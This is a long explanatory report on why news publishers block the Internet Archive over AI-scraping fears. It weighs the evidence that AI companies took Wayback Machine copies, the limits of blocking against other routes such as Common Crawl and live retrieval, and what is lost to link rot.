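Meredith Broussard, a data journalist and professor at New York University, told Deck and Tameez that AI companies are "the catalyst for the latest skirmish in a very old battle." She thinks the dispute began with the Archive itself. She described the Archive as an old-school organisation that believes information should be free, and said that people with money invested in the information have other priorities. News companies guard their intellectual property more closely as their margins shrink.

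The Washington Post and the Times made their robots.txt entries before ChatGPT existed, which partly supports her view. But USA Today Co. added its entries in the year it signed with Perplexity, and its sites made up most of Nieman Lab's January count. An old disagreement may explain why publishers distrusted the Archive, but the new market for their stories better explains why so many of their sites acted in 2025 and 2026.

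Opponents of the restrictions compare the Internet Archive to a library. *Blocking The Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026), an essay by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation published on Techdirt, likens the restrictions to a newspaper forbidding libraries to keep copies of it. Masnick made the same argument against USA Today Co. in February, writing that libraries exist to preserve published work and have "always preserved materials that were protected by copyright law". He called the idea that a publisher must block an archive to protect such work "technologically and historically illiterate".

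He is right about the history. A library that kept bound volumes of the local paper did not weaken the paper's copyright, and publishers tolerated the practice for generations.

Publishers answer that no machine could copy a library shelf in bulk. A reader takes down one volume at a time, and photocopying a century of issues would take years, but a program can request saved web pages day and night and turn them into a dataset. Hahn's worry about the API is a version of this argument, and The Next Web makes the general point that others can get at the Archive's data whatever the Archive intends.

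At least one large newspaper charged separately for bulk copies, even when the customer was a library. Dave Hansen, who directs the Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for authors, recalled on the podcast that three or four years earlier he had worked with a library on a licence for the newspaper's data, at a six-figure price. The newspaper already treated a collection for computers to process as a different product from one for people to read, and the library comparison omits this difference.

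When the January count came out, J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, wrote, "This absolutely sucks. It's also rational." His reasoning was that AI scraping breaks the loose social contract that made something like the Archive possible.

Graham replies that the Archive has kept its part of that contract. In Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is*, he called the publishers' concerns "understandable, but unfounded", because the Archive works hard to prevent large-scale commercial scraping. It limits how fast anyone can request pages, watches for automated traffic and works with Cloudflare to detect bots. If these measures work, the Wayback Machine is mainly useful for reading individual pages, not for collecting them in bulk. The Guardian's arrangement with the Archive already relies on much the same distinction.

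## Have AI companies taken news stories from the Wayback Machine?

By mid-2026, no news publisher had publicly shown that an AI company took its stories from the Wayback Machine. Deck and Tameez wrote in May that none had confirmed a case to Nieman Lab. The Guardian had already told them that it hadn't documented any specific instances and was acting proactively, according to a passage Techdirt quotes. Deck later said on the radio programme Marketplace Tech that many publishers acted because they feared proxy scraping, which means taking a publisher's content from a third party that holds a copy. He said none could name a company that had done it or offer other direct evidence, in remarks the Internet Archive quotes on its help page about the dispute.

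The New York Times has come closest to claiming that AI companies have taken its stories from the Wayback Machine. A spokesperson told WIRED that its content "is being used" by AI companies, but the paper declined to say whether this was already happening or hypothetical.

The lack of evidence doesn't rule out scraping through the Wayback Machine, because publishers can't easily detect it. A program that copies a story from the Wayback Machine contacts the Archive's servers, so the visit doesn't appear in the newspaper's own logs. The logs that worried The Guardian showed that the Archive was saving many of its pages, but couldn't show who later opened the copies.

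The Archive can see who requests its saved pages, and the AI companies presumably know where their training data came from, but neither side has published enough to show whether the companies took news stories from the Wayback Machine. Lawsuits may force the companies to make some of their records public. Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive* lists suits by news publishers against OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity, Cohere and Google, though it doesn't tie any of the suits to the Archive.

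A newspaper could also look for evidence in what chatbots write. Suppose the paper that covered the landfill vote removed a wrong figure from its story an hour after publication, and only a snapshot preserved it. If a chatbot later repeated that figure, it would be decent evidence that the chatbot's maker had used the Archive, or some other collection with the same early copy. None of the publishers in Deck's reporting produced evidence of this kind.

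### Pages, APIs and bulk files

An AI company could get news text out of the Archive in at least three ways, though people on both sides talk about scraping it as if it were a single activity. The company could use a program to copy text from the saved pages that any reader can open, use an API, or obtain the crawl files, the large files in which the Archive stores what its crawlers collect. Outsiders can attempt the first two without asking anyone, but they normally can't get the crawl files unless the Archive provides them.

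A company that used the API would probably have to open each saved page too. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the Wayback Machine has three public APIs. These are Save Page Now, the availability check, and CDX, which lists the snapshots of a page or a whole site. They make it much faster to find the stories, but none of them returns a file of article texts.

Robert Hahn of The Guardian worried that AI businesses could use the Archive's API to "suck out the IP", meaning the paper's intellectual property. That overstates what the Wayback Machine's APIs supply, though they do supply a complete list of addresses, which is a big part of collecting articles. Hahn was describing a risk, not something he had seen, and no public evidence shows an AI company using the API to collect news.

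Some observers say AI companies use the Archive. Michael Nelson, a computer scientist at Old Dominion University, told Nieman Lab that people see Common Crawl and the Internet Archive as good guys, and that both are "used by 'the bad guys' like OpenAI". In the remark Techdirt quotes, he gave no example and didn't say which of the Archive's collections he meant. Since he named the two organisations together, he may have been thinking mainly of Common Crawl.

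### Saved pages in a training dataset

AI developers have probably already obtained some text from the Wayback Machine through its public pages. A reader raised this objection in reply to Mark Graham's essay on Techdirt, writing that the Archive "has already appeared in AI datasets". C4, a large collection of web text that Google built for training language models, is one dataset that outsiders have been able to examine. The Washington Post published an analysis of it in April 2023, and web.archive.org, the Wayback Machine's address, was reportedly among the dataset's larger sources.

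Google doesn't offer C4 for download, so the Post used a re-creation by the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources*, two of the journalists explain that the institute first gave them a list of the 1,000 largest sites. Those sites held only 8% of the dataset's tokens, the words and pieces of words that developers divide training text into. The institute then gave them the full list of 15.7 million sites. The Post ranked the sites by number of tokens and published a tool that let anyone look up a site.

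C4 is a filtered version of a single edition of Common Crawl (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). Any saved pages in it are there because Common Crawl's crawler opened them in the Wayback Machine, so Google did not need to visit the Archive itself. If the landfill story had reached C4 this way, the Archive would have copied it first, then Common Crawl, then Google. The newspaper would have found only the Archive's visit in its logs.

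The ranking doesn't show how much of this text was news, because it counts every saved page under web.archive.org, whether from a newspaper, a government department or a hobby site.

A high-ranking site can also supply a very small share of the dataset. In *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, the programmer and blogger Tietze (2023) used the Post's tool to look up his own sites and listed washingtonpost.com for comparison. It ranked 11th of all sites with 55 million tokens, or 0.04% of the total, and no lower-ranked site supplied more. At roughly 1,000 tokens an article, that is still about 55,000 articles, and a site with a tenth of the Post's tokens could hold several thousand news stories.

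The same figures show that Google had a more direct source for the Post's stories. C4 included them under the newspaper's own web address because Common Crawl had copied them from its site. The Wayback Machine's copies would have added mainly stories that had changed since publication or disappeared from the newspapers' own sites.

C4 also dates from 2020 or earlier, at least two years before ChatGPT and five years before the recent wave of restrictions. It is reasonable evidence that saved pages could end up in training data at that time through a crawl of the whole web. It doesn't show that any company went to the Wayback Machine to get news, or that a crawler could collect as much there today.

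### Reddit's accusation

The most direct public accusation comes from the discussion site Reddit, not a news publisher. In August 2025 Reddit said it had caught AI companies scraping its data from the Wayback Machine, according to a report in the technology news site The Verge that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Reddit responded by blocking the Archive's crawler from its posts, comments and user profiles, leaving only its homepage open.

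If Reddit is right, AI companies have deliberately copied saved pages, which goes well beyond what C4 suggests. They may have found the pages through the Archive's lists of addresses, but nothing in Reddit's accusation indicates that they received crawl files.

The quoted report doesn't name the companies or explain how Reddit caught them. Reddit, like a newspaper, would have had trouble seeing traffic on the Archive's servers. It might have noticed deleted posts in a chatbot's answers, or someone might have told it, but this is guesswork. Reddit also sells its content to AI companies, which gives it a reason to block access to a free copy.

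Reddit's financial interest isn't a good enough reason to dismiss its claim. The Guardian has a similar interest, but it said openly that it had documented no scraping and was acting as a precaution. Reddit could have given the same explanation, but instead said that the scraping had happened.

Reddit has made a similar complaint about access through Google. In the podcast transcript published by the Internet Archive, Mike Masnick describes Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, a company that scrapes Google's search results and sells them in a form that programs can use. Reddit has a licensing deal with Google and, as Masnick explains it, worries that AI companies can get its posts through SerpApi without making a deal with either company. Masnick thinks the legal argument is a stretch, but news publishers fear the same business problem, in which a buyer gets the text from somebody who already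 has a copy.

Reddit's claim is somewhat relevant to newspapers because the Wayback Machine saves their pages too. If AI companies could collect saved Reddit threads in 2025, they could probably also have collected saved news stories from any publisher that had no special protection, though it is less clear whether any did.

### The outage of May 2023

On a Sunday in May 2023, 64 machines rented from Amazon's cloud service sent the Archive tens of thousands of requests per second and brought archive.org down for about an hour. Engineers restored the service by blocking the machines' addresses, but a couple of hours later another 64 addresses did the same thing and took the site down for about another hour. Kahle described both outages on the Archive's blog but didn't say who was responsible. Graham blamed an AI company that was harvesting data at an "extreme rate", according to AlternativeTo's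 *Internet Archive overwhelmed by AI data harvesting company*.

Kahle wrote that the company's requests were for public domain OCR files, which contain text that software has extracted from scanned pages using optical character recognition (The Desk, 2023). Anyone may copy public domain works, and these files belong to the Archive's collection of digitised books and documents, which is separate from the Wayback Machine. The outage is therefore not evidence that an AI company copied saved news pages, used the Wayback Machine's APIs or received crawl files.

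The incident does show that an AI company wanted the Archive's text in bulk and was willing to take it without arranging this first. It also shows the limits of the Archive's defences at the time. Staff noticed because the site went down, and blocking the first set of addresses stopped the requests for only a couple of hours. A company that requested the same files more slowly might have gone unnoticed.

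Graham told Nieman Lab, in an interview that a reader quoted on Techdirt, that the Archive contacted the people responsible, who apologised, stopped and made a donation. The Archive evidently learned who they were, so it may have a suspect even when it doesn't publicly name a company.

Other libraries and museums have had similar trouble. Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, describes reports from late 2024 that bots were overloading the servers of online heritage collections, sometimes until they failed. The bots were reportedly collecting everything they could to build datasets for training AI models. This makes it more believable that such bots would also visit the Wayback Machine, which is far larger than most of these collections, but it isn't evidence that they did.

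### What the Archive shares in bulk

A company that received the Archive's crawl files could skip the slow work of opening pages one by one. Graham said in the Internet Archive's podcast that the files behind the Wayback Machine are "generally not publicly accessible". The one exception he gave is a collection of saved US government material, which the Archive and its partners package and offer in bulk to researchers and others. News publishers have little reason to object to the release of that collection.

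HPLT, a European research project on language technology, may be another exception. It reportedly built language-model datasets partly from Internet Archive crawls. Outsiders can't normally download the crawl files, so the Archive presumably cooperated. If so, the files were shared, not scraped, and a publisher's complaint would be with the Archive. Text from the Archive's crawls could also reach model developers without anyone using the Wayback Machine. This would not show that a commercial AI company had received such files, or how much news they contained.

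The Archive was openly interested in working with AI companies in 2023. Shortly before the outage, Kahle proposed a service that would check chatbots' statements against the Archive's books, newspapers, magazines, broadcasts and saved web pages, so that the chatbots could cite evidence for and against them. Kahle thought the Archive's decades of human writing might become "invaluable" as AI-generated text spread, and he invited companies to contact Graham.

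Kahle was proposing a way to look up and cite sources, not to hand over text for training. But News Corp's paid deal with Meta also covers looking up stories to answer users' questions. A publisher that read the proposal could reasonably wonder whether the Archive would one day offer AI companies a competing service. The proposal is more than three years old, though, and Graham's recent statements are all about keeping bulk users out.

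### How the Archive limits automated copying

The Archive's best-documented defences apply to the public pages. One is that the Wayback Machine is slow. If it gave each visitor one page every five seconds (an invented figure), a person reading old articles would hardly notice, but a program would need about 58 days to collect a million of them. That delay would inconvenience a large AI company but not stop it, and the company could shorten it by spreading the requests over many machines.

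For this reason, the Archive can't rely on speed limits alone and also has to recognise automated traffic, partly with Cloudflare's help. Graham wrote on Techdirt that the Archive responds to "new scraping patterns as they emerge". This suggests that people keep trying to scrape the Archive, though he didn't say who they are or how often they succeed.

The Archive has also changed its defences since the 2023 outage. After cyberattacks took it offline in October 2024, Kahle wrote that it had tightened its firewalls and changed how data moves through its systems, which gave it better monitoring and control. The Archive made these changes to withstand attacks, but they should also help against aggressive scrapers.

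Two anonymous readers of Techdirt described opposite problems with such defences. One, who runs several websites, said AI crawlers had got around every blocking measure over several years by moving to other networks. The other complained that the Archive's new anti-bot measures had locked them out for 15 minutes after they opened two articles. Neither account can be checked, but they are compatible, because a limit strict enough to lock out a researcher can still fail to stop a company with thousands of addresses.

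The Archive can make a site's stories harder to find by switching off its listing of the site's addresses, as it has for the Times. Graham said on the Internet Archive's podcast that the Archive had reduced bulk access "especially from certain news organizations", in some cases after they raised concerns. A small paper that has never contacted the Archive may not have this protection.

The Archive's terms of use also limit its collections to scholarship and research, Graham told Deck and Tameez. The terms mainly give the Archive grounds to object when it catches a violation. They don't prevent violations by themselves, and an AI company might argue that training a model is research.

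On 12 January 2026, the Archive's robots.txt file at archive.org contained the words "Please crawl our files" and a request to do so responsibly. It disallowed no specific crawler, including those of the major AI companies, according to a Nieman Lab passage that a reader quoted under Graham's essay on Techdirt. Snapshots are at web.archive.org, which can have a separate file with different rules, so the invitation may not have covered saved news stories. Still, publishers who were asking the Archive to take AI scraping seriously could fairly have expected it to disallow the AI companies' crawlers. That would have taken almost no effort, and it would have kept out any company that honours such requests.

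Graham writes in *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine* that the Archive's systems are "designed for people, not bulk extraction". This is fair for the pages but less so for the APIs, which are meant for programs to use.

Nobody has published a measurement of how well these defences work. The Archive could report how many automated requests it refuses, but this number would leave out the scrapers it failed to notice. A better test would be to let outside researchers try to collect a large set of saved stories and publish how far they got. Until then, publishers have only the Archive's word that the defences are good enough. Graham concedes that "systems can always be improved" and says the Archive is working with publishers on technical solutions.

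### Is "unfounded" right, and is "backdoor"?

The Archive calls publishers' concerns unfounded, but for news stories "unproven" would be more accurate. Its help page credits Deck with explaining that the concerns are unfounded, but in the quoted interview Deck said that publishers had no direct evidence. A concern can have a sound basis before anyone has proved a case. An AI company took text from the Archive in bulk in 2023, and Reddit says that others took saved pages. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Director Pushes Back on AI Scraping Fears Driving Archive Blocks* even includes Reddit among the organisations with unfounded concerns, without mentioning that Reddit claimed to have caught someone.

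Graham put it better on the podcast, when he said there was "very little, if any, evidence" of a threat to news organisations. That wording allows that the evidence may be scarce because it is hard to collect.

Publishers call the Wayback Machine a "backdoor", which is accurate in that they don't control the saved copies. But the word also suggests an easy route that AI companies are known to use. Nieman Lab's January newsletter said more carefully that publishers were examining archives as "potential backdoors". Copying a newspaper's whole archive through the Wayback Machine would be slow, and the Internet Archive would try to stop it. The crawl files that would make it quick are generally closed.

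AI training data probably includes small amounts of news from pages saved by the Wayback Machine, mixed in with the rest of the web, as C4 suggests. Deliberate copying by AI companies is also plausible, mainly because of Reddit's statement. But there is no public evidence that any company has used the Wayback Machine to collect a newspaper's whole archive, which is what publishers that sell their archives have most reason to fear.

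## Does blocking the Archive keep news out of AI systems?

Blocking the Archive closes one of at least seven routes by which a news story can reach an AI company, and it does nothing about stories the Archive has already saved. The block's value to a publisher depends on how many of the other routes the publisher has closed and how much each one costs an AI company to use.

### Seven routes for one story

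Suppose the small daily paper published its landfill story in January 2025 and hard-blocked the Archive's crawlers a year later. The Wayback Machine probably has a snapshot from the story's first week, and the block doesn't remove it. A follow-up story in March 2026 would mostly stay out of the Wayback Machine, but it could still reach AI systems by all the other routes.

| Route | Does blocking the Archive close it? | What the newspaper could do about it |
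|---|---|---|
| An AI company's own training crawler copies the page | No | Disallow or hard-block that crawler |
| A scraping service copies the page for an AI company | No | Try to detect the service, which may look like a human reader |
| Common Crawl copies the page and publishes it in bulk | No | Disallow Common Crawl's crawler, which affects only future copies |
| Another site reposts the story | No | Change the syndication contract or ask for removal |
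| A commercial news database licenses the story to an AI company | No | Change the terms of its own licence |
| An AI assistant looks the story up while answering a question | No | Hard-block the assistant, or opt out of AI search |
| An AI company copies a snapshot from the Wayback Machine | Only for stories not yet saved | Ask the Archive for exclusion or filtering |

Copies on other sites are the hardest to control. A news agency may rewrite a newspaper's story, a web portal may carry it under an agreement with the paper's owner, and a reader may paste it into a forum. The newspaper's robots.txt file applies only to its own site, so it doesn't cover these copies.

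Many newspapers also license their text to commercial databases such as LexisNexis and Factiva, which companies, law firms and libraries pay to search. The contracts determine whether a database may pass stories on to an AI developer. These contracts are usually private, so outsiders can't tell how much news has reached developers this way.

### How often do AI bots ignore robots.txt?

The simplest place for AI crawlers to get the landfill story is the newspaper's own website. If the paper disallows them there, keeping the story out of AI systems depends largely on whether they comply.

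The most widely reported figures on how often AI bots violate robots.txt come from TollBit, a company that detects AI bots on publishers' sites and helps publishers charge them. TollBit gains customers when publishers conclude that robots.txt doesn't work. Its *State of the Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024. By the last quarter of 2025 the share was 30%, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. For ChatGPT-User, the program that opens web pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, it was 42%.

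These percentages can rise without any bot behaving worse. A bot that never reads robots.txt breaks the rules whenever it visits a site that disallows it, so its rate doubles if twice as many of the sites it visits disallow it. The 42% for ChatGPT-User might therefore mean only that 42% of the pages it requested were on sites that disallowed it. TollBit also counts any request for a disallowed page, which may include requests that the site's server refused.

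Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* describes TollBit's report on the first half of 2026, which covers 3,906 publishers and bots from 40 companies. On European sites, about 15% of the page-fetching bots TollBit identified reached pages the sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The 15% figure measures something different from the earlier 30%, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named them.

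Results also depend on which company's customers are in the sample. TollBit found that AI bots scraped the median European site four times as much as the median North American one. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome told Digiday that they see no consistent gap like this in their own data.

Academic studies give a more favourable picture of the big companies' crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite one study that found moderate compliance with robots.txt, with some violations by bots using a false name. Another found that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt.

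The two sets of findings are compatible if training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt and the programs that fetch pages for a user often don't. The companies' documents are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI's documentation says robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person starts each visit, and Perplexity takes the same position on its page fetcher, PPC Land reports. Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. OpenAI's wording about ChatGPT-User's compliance was still in place for most of the quarter in which TollBit measured 42%, because OpenAI didn't remove it until 9 December 2025.

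Counts of named bots leave out scrapers that disguise themselves. Services such as Firecrawl, Apify and Zyte fetch pages for AI developers, and part of what they sell is a way past anti-bot tools. TollBit, which keeps an index of such services, reports that some appear in a site's logs as an ordinary Chrome browser and can solve the puzzles meant to keep bots out. Many don't follow robots.txt by default (TollBit, 2026). If one of these services copied the landfill story, the newspaper would probably mistake it for a reader.

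A hard block works better against bots that give their real names. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of the web, has blocked training crawlers and page-fetching assistants by default on pages with ads, for domains that newly join its service. Publishers are still at a disadvantage, though. Toshit Panigrahi, chief executive of TollBit, which sells an alternative to blocking, told Digiday that most publishers can afford only one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools.

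### Common Crawl

If Common Crawl has already copied a newspaper's old stories, an AI developer can get them without visiting the newspaper's site. A program can download Common Crawl's files and pick out the stories by their web addresses, which is much easier than opening them one by one in the Wayback Machine.

Developers have used Common Crawl heavily. The Atlantic's 2025 investigation found that millions of paywalled articles had gone to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others despite publishers' objections, according to PPC Land (2026). Common Crawl's executive director replied that publishers should have kept such content off the internet. That is a reasonable answer to a free local paper but a poor one to a paper that put its stories behind a paywall to limit who could read them.

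A publisher can disallow CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. In IPTC's survey, 41.3% of large publishers did so. A March 2026 study by BuzzStream, which sells software for publicity campaigns, found that around 70% of the sites it examined did. BuzzStream concentrated on the biggest news sites, which probably explains much of the difference.

In IPTC's figures, 10.6% of publishers disallowed archive.org_bot, the Wayback Machine's main crawler, so at most 10.6% disallowed both it and Common Crawl's CCBot. At least 30.7% disallowed CCBot but not archive.org_bot, which means most publishers that disallowed CCBot left the Wayback Machine's main crawler alone. Disallowing CCBot first is sensible if the aim is to keep text away from AI developers.

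Disallowing CCBot doesn't remove copies that Common Crawl has already published. If the landfill story appeared in a spring 2025 edition, any developer that downloaded that edition still has the story.

Articles from newspapers outside the US are now more likely to reach AI systems through Common Crawl. Grzegorz Piechota, a researcher at the news media association INMA, calculated that European country domains made up 4.75% of the pages Common Crawl captured in 2009 and almost 30% in 2026, Digiday reports. He attributes the change to AI companies' demand for text in more languages.

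### Looking a story up to answer a question

If a resident asks a chatbot why the landfill is closing, the chatbot can search the web and read the newspaper's story. The story then reaches an AI system without being in its training data or coming from an archive.

Visits to answer questions are now a large share of what AI bots do on news sites. In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit counted almost five such visits to national news sites for each visit by a training crawler. Between then and the end of the year, training crawls on its customers' sites fell by around 15%, while visits to answer questions rose by about 33%. Cloudflare reports the reverse trend across its much larger network, where training rose from 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The two companies cover different sites and months, and Cloudflare counts only the crawlers whose purpose it can identify.

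Blocking AI companies' bots doesn't reliably keep a news site out of AI answers. BuzzStream's *Do News Publishers That Block AI Crawlers Get Cited Less Often?* found that AI products still cited 70.6% of the leading news sites that disallowed ChatGPT-User and 82.4% of those that disallowed OAI-SearchBot, which OpenAI uses for ChatGPT's search feature. The study covered 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google products, in response to 3,600 prompts.

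BuzzStream's figures are less damning than they look. A site counts as appearing if it receives just one of the 4 million citations. The business news site CNBC, which disallows all three of OpenAI's bots, appeared 1,298 times, about 0.03% of the total. Some citations came from Google, which doesn't use OpenAI's crawlers.

BuzzStream also found that 92.3% of sites disallowing Google-Extended still appeared. This is expected because the Google-Extended setting governs training for Google's Gemini models and does not affect which pages Google's search products cite.

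About 70% of ChatGPT's citations in the study came from sites that disallowed its retrieval bots. BuzzStream suggests several explanations. The bots may ignore the sites' instructions, or OpenAI may have stored the pages before the sites disallowed the bots. ChatGPT may also take the headline, address and short extract from a search engine's results without opening the page. If so, it could cite the landfill story after reading only two lines of it.

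Almost no publishers have used a new setting that removes their sites from Google's AI Overviews, the AI answers that appear above ordinary search results and draw on pages in Google's search index. Until 2026, a site could stay out of the overviews only by giving up search traffic. The new setting, which Google opened to every site on 31 August 2026, carries no penalty in ordinary search.

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) checked 14,871 sites that disallow AI crawlers and found that more than 99.5% still appeared in AI Overviews a week later. By mid-November, there was still no sign that news publishers or other sites were leaving. Only a site's owner can see the setting for leaving AI Overviews, so Liu inferred departures from missing citations. This method would, if anything, overcount departures, though it could miss a site that removed only one section.

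They stayed even though, in two experiments that Liu cites, the overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on searches where they appeared. A publisher may prefer a mention that brings few clicks to seeing a competitor mentioned instead. Many publishers that refuse to supply training data evidently don't want to keep their news out of AI systems altogether.

### Can closing one route still matter?

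The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) claims in the headline of its essay that blocking the Archive "won't stop AI". The routes above support this claim, but EFF doesn't examine them. Instead, it compares the Archive to libraries and argues that copying pages to make them searchable is legal. Those are reasons to let the Archive continue, but they don't show whether blocking it makes a publisher's text safer.

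The best reply to EFF is that a block can help publishers even if AI companies have other ways to get their articles, as long as it makes the articles harder to get without permission.

In the invented licensing example, copying most of a $5 million archive from the Wayback Machine cost an AI company $1.5 million, including lawsuit risk. Suppose the company could extract the same stories from Common Crawl's files for $1.1 million, also including lawsuit risk. It would then have little reason to pay the newspaper more than that, whether or not the Wayback Machine had copies, so restricting the Archive would not raise the price the newspaper could charge.

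If the newspaper had kept its stories out of Common Crawl from the start, the Wayback Machine would be the cheapest source. If the next cheapest were a scraping service at $2.5 million, removing the Wayback Machine's copies from view would raise the most the company would pay from about $1.5 million to about $2.5 million. The newspaper would need an exclusion to do this, because a hard block alone would not remove those copies from view.

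Restricting the Archive makes most sense for a publisher that has already closed the easier routes to its stories. A newspaper with a strict paywall, hard blocks against AI crawlers and few reposted stories might qualify, but a free local paper whose stories have been in Common Crawl for ten years would not. Few publishers even ask all AI bots to stay away. BuzzStream's *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?* found that 79% of top news sites disallowed at least one training bot, but only 14% disallowed all the AI bots it checked. The sample was 100 leading US and UK sites, according to Search Engine Journal's *Most Major News Publishers Block AI Training & Retrieval Bots*.

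Old stories are a partial exception. If a newspaper has deleted or changed a story, and Common Crawl missed the original, the Wayback Machine may hold the only public copy. But an AI company would need a strong reason to seek out that particular text, since most training depends on large quantities of text, not on any one article.

Cloudflare makes the strongest case that blocking helps publishers sell their content. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) argues that publishers made their content scarce by controlling access to their sites, and that this scarcity led to better deals. It reports more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. Cloudflare sells the blocking tools and counts nearly 80% of leading AI companies as customers, so it would benefit from a market that ran through its network.

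The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Weiss and colleagues don't compare the deals of publishers that blocked with those of publishers that didn't, and the number of deals would probably have grown anyway as AI companies' revenue grew. They also concede that licensing is unlikely to fully replace the income publishers are losing.

Some publishers use blocks to enforce a licensing deal. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found news outlets that disallowed all the popular AI crawlers except one, whose operator had a licence. Such a publisher could reasonably want to block access to the Archive's free copies too. A publisher that is suing might also want to show that it refused permission wherever it could, though the legal force of robots.txt is disputed.

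All these benefits depend on AI companies being willing to use the Wayback Machine. Public evidence that they have taken news from it is weak, so the gain from blocking it could be close to zero.

### Does blocking make a publisher harder to find?

Mike Masnick argued on Techdirt that publishers that block archival crawlers may hurt themselves by becoming invisible in the systems people use to find news. He wrote that as AI takes over search, "being absent from training datasets increasingly means being absent from results".

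Disallowing archive.org_bot, which saves pages for the Wayback Machine, does not affect AI companies' training or search crawlers. A training crawler collects text for future models, while a search crawler finds pages that an assistant can cite today. OpenAI treats the two separately, so a site can disallow GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

In BuzzStream's study, about 95% of ChatGPT's citations came from sites that disallowed training bots, which also counts against Masnick's argument about training. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many of those sites' older stories were probably already in the training data, and a model might recommend a newspaper partly because it was trained on its stories. But there is no sign so far that refusing to supply training data makes a news site disappear from AI search.

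He has a better case on search crawlers. According to OpenAI's documentation, sites that opt out of OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, except as plain links. Liu reports that a 2026 study by Yu-Kai Lin found that news sites fell in traffic rankings after they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not after they blocked its training crawler.

The best-known study of traffic, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025), doesn't make this distinction. Zhao and Berman recorded when each of 30 newspaper sites first disallowed any AI crawler, then compared its traffic with that of sites that hadn't yet done so or never did. Weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to the comparison sites in the six weeks after a site first disallowed a crawler, with a plausible range from about 1% to 13%.

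That estimate uses data from the traffic tracker SimilarWeb. Two other sources gave almost the same figure, but with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. One of them, Comscore's panel of US households, records only people's browsing, so the 7% drop there, if real, can't simply be a loss of bot traffic.

The paper's April 2026 revision is much less alarming than the first version, which estimated a loss of 23% of monthly visits. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. The data also end in May 2024, before Google introduced AI Overviews, so they offer little evidence about how people find news now.

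Zhao and Berman think the most likely cause is that chatbots mentioned the papers less often, so fewer people went to their sites directly. Six weeks seems very quick for this. Chatbots sent newspapers little traffic at the time, and disallowing a training crawler can't affect a model that a company has already trained. Zhao and Berman did check for other explanations, and found that traffic hadn't been falling differently before the blocks and that 19 of the 24 sites that blocked made no other change to robots.txt around the same time.

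Smaller sites, those ranked 101 to 500 by traffic, showed no loss, with an estimate slightly above zero. Most of the sites in Nieman Lab's May count are local, so the 7% figure probably wouldn't apply to most of them even if they had blocked AI crawlers.

None of these studies covered publishers that blocked the Internet Archive, and there is little reason to expect that blocking it would have the same effect on traffic. A reader who looks for the landfill story through Google or ChatGPT gets a link to the newspaper's own site, and blocking archive.org_bot does not make that site less visible to either service.

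## What is lost when a news site is no longer archived?

When a newspaper blocks the Archive, it hurts people who look for a story after the newspaper has deleted it, rewritten it or gone out of business. Current readers are unaffected because they can still open the story on the newspaper's own site. How much later readers lose depends on how often web pages disappear and how many of those pages the Wayback Machine would otherwise have saved.

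### How much of the web disappears

The best-known figures on link rot, the gradual loss of web pages that leaves links to them broken, come from the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. For *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took about 91,000 pages from Common Crawl's collection for each year from 2013 to 2023, roughly a million in all, and tried to open them in autumn 2023. They found that 38% of the pages from 2013 and 25% of the whole sample were gone. Most of the missing pages had been on sites that still worked, but 9% of the whole sample had been on sites that no longer existed.

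The 38% is a share of all kinds of web pages, not just news stories. It is also a conservative figure, because the researchers counted a page as gone only if its domain had disappeared or its server returned one of nine error codes. A page that someone had completely rewritten counted as still there.

Pew separately took 500,000 pages from 2,063 news sites and tested their links to other sites. About 5% of those links were dead, and 23% of the pages had at least one dead link. These figures don't measure how quickly news stories themselves disappear.

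Sawood Alam, who leads research for the Wayback Machine, looked up Pew's addresses there and published the results in the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026). The Wayback Machine had copies of about 38% of the dead pages from 2013. By coincidence, Pew had also found that 38% of its sampled pages from 2013 were dead. Multiplying the two percentages gives the figure of about 15% that campaigners quote, which is the share of all the sampled 2013 pages, including those that still work, that are dead but have an archived copy.

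Of every 1,000 pages from 2013, about 620 still worked ten years later. The Wayback Machine had about 145 of the 380 that didn't, and the other 235 or so were missing from both the live web and the archive.

The Archive's own publicity gets this wrong. In the summary of his post, Alam writes that the Wayback Machine has rescued roughly 15% "of those otherwise dead pages", which would be only 57 of the 380, less than half the actual number. The Internet Archive's help page about the dispute repeats the mistake. *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today*, a press release from the US digital rights group Fight for the Future, is ambiguous because it describes 38% of old pages as lost "except for the 15% of those pages" that the Archive has. Alam (2025) had already given the correct version in *Lost, But Preserved*, a set of conference slides.

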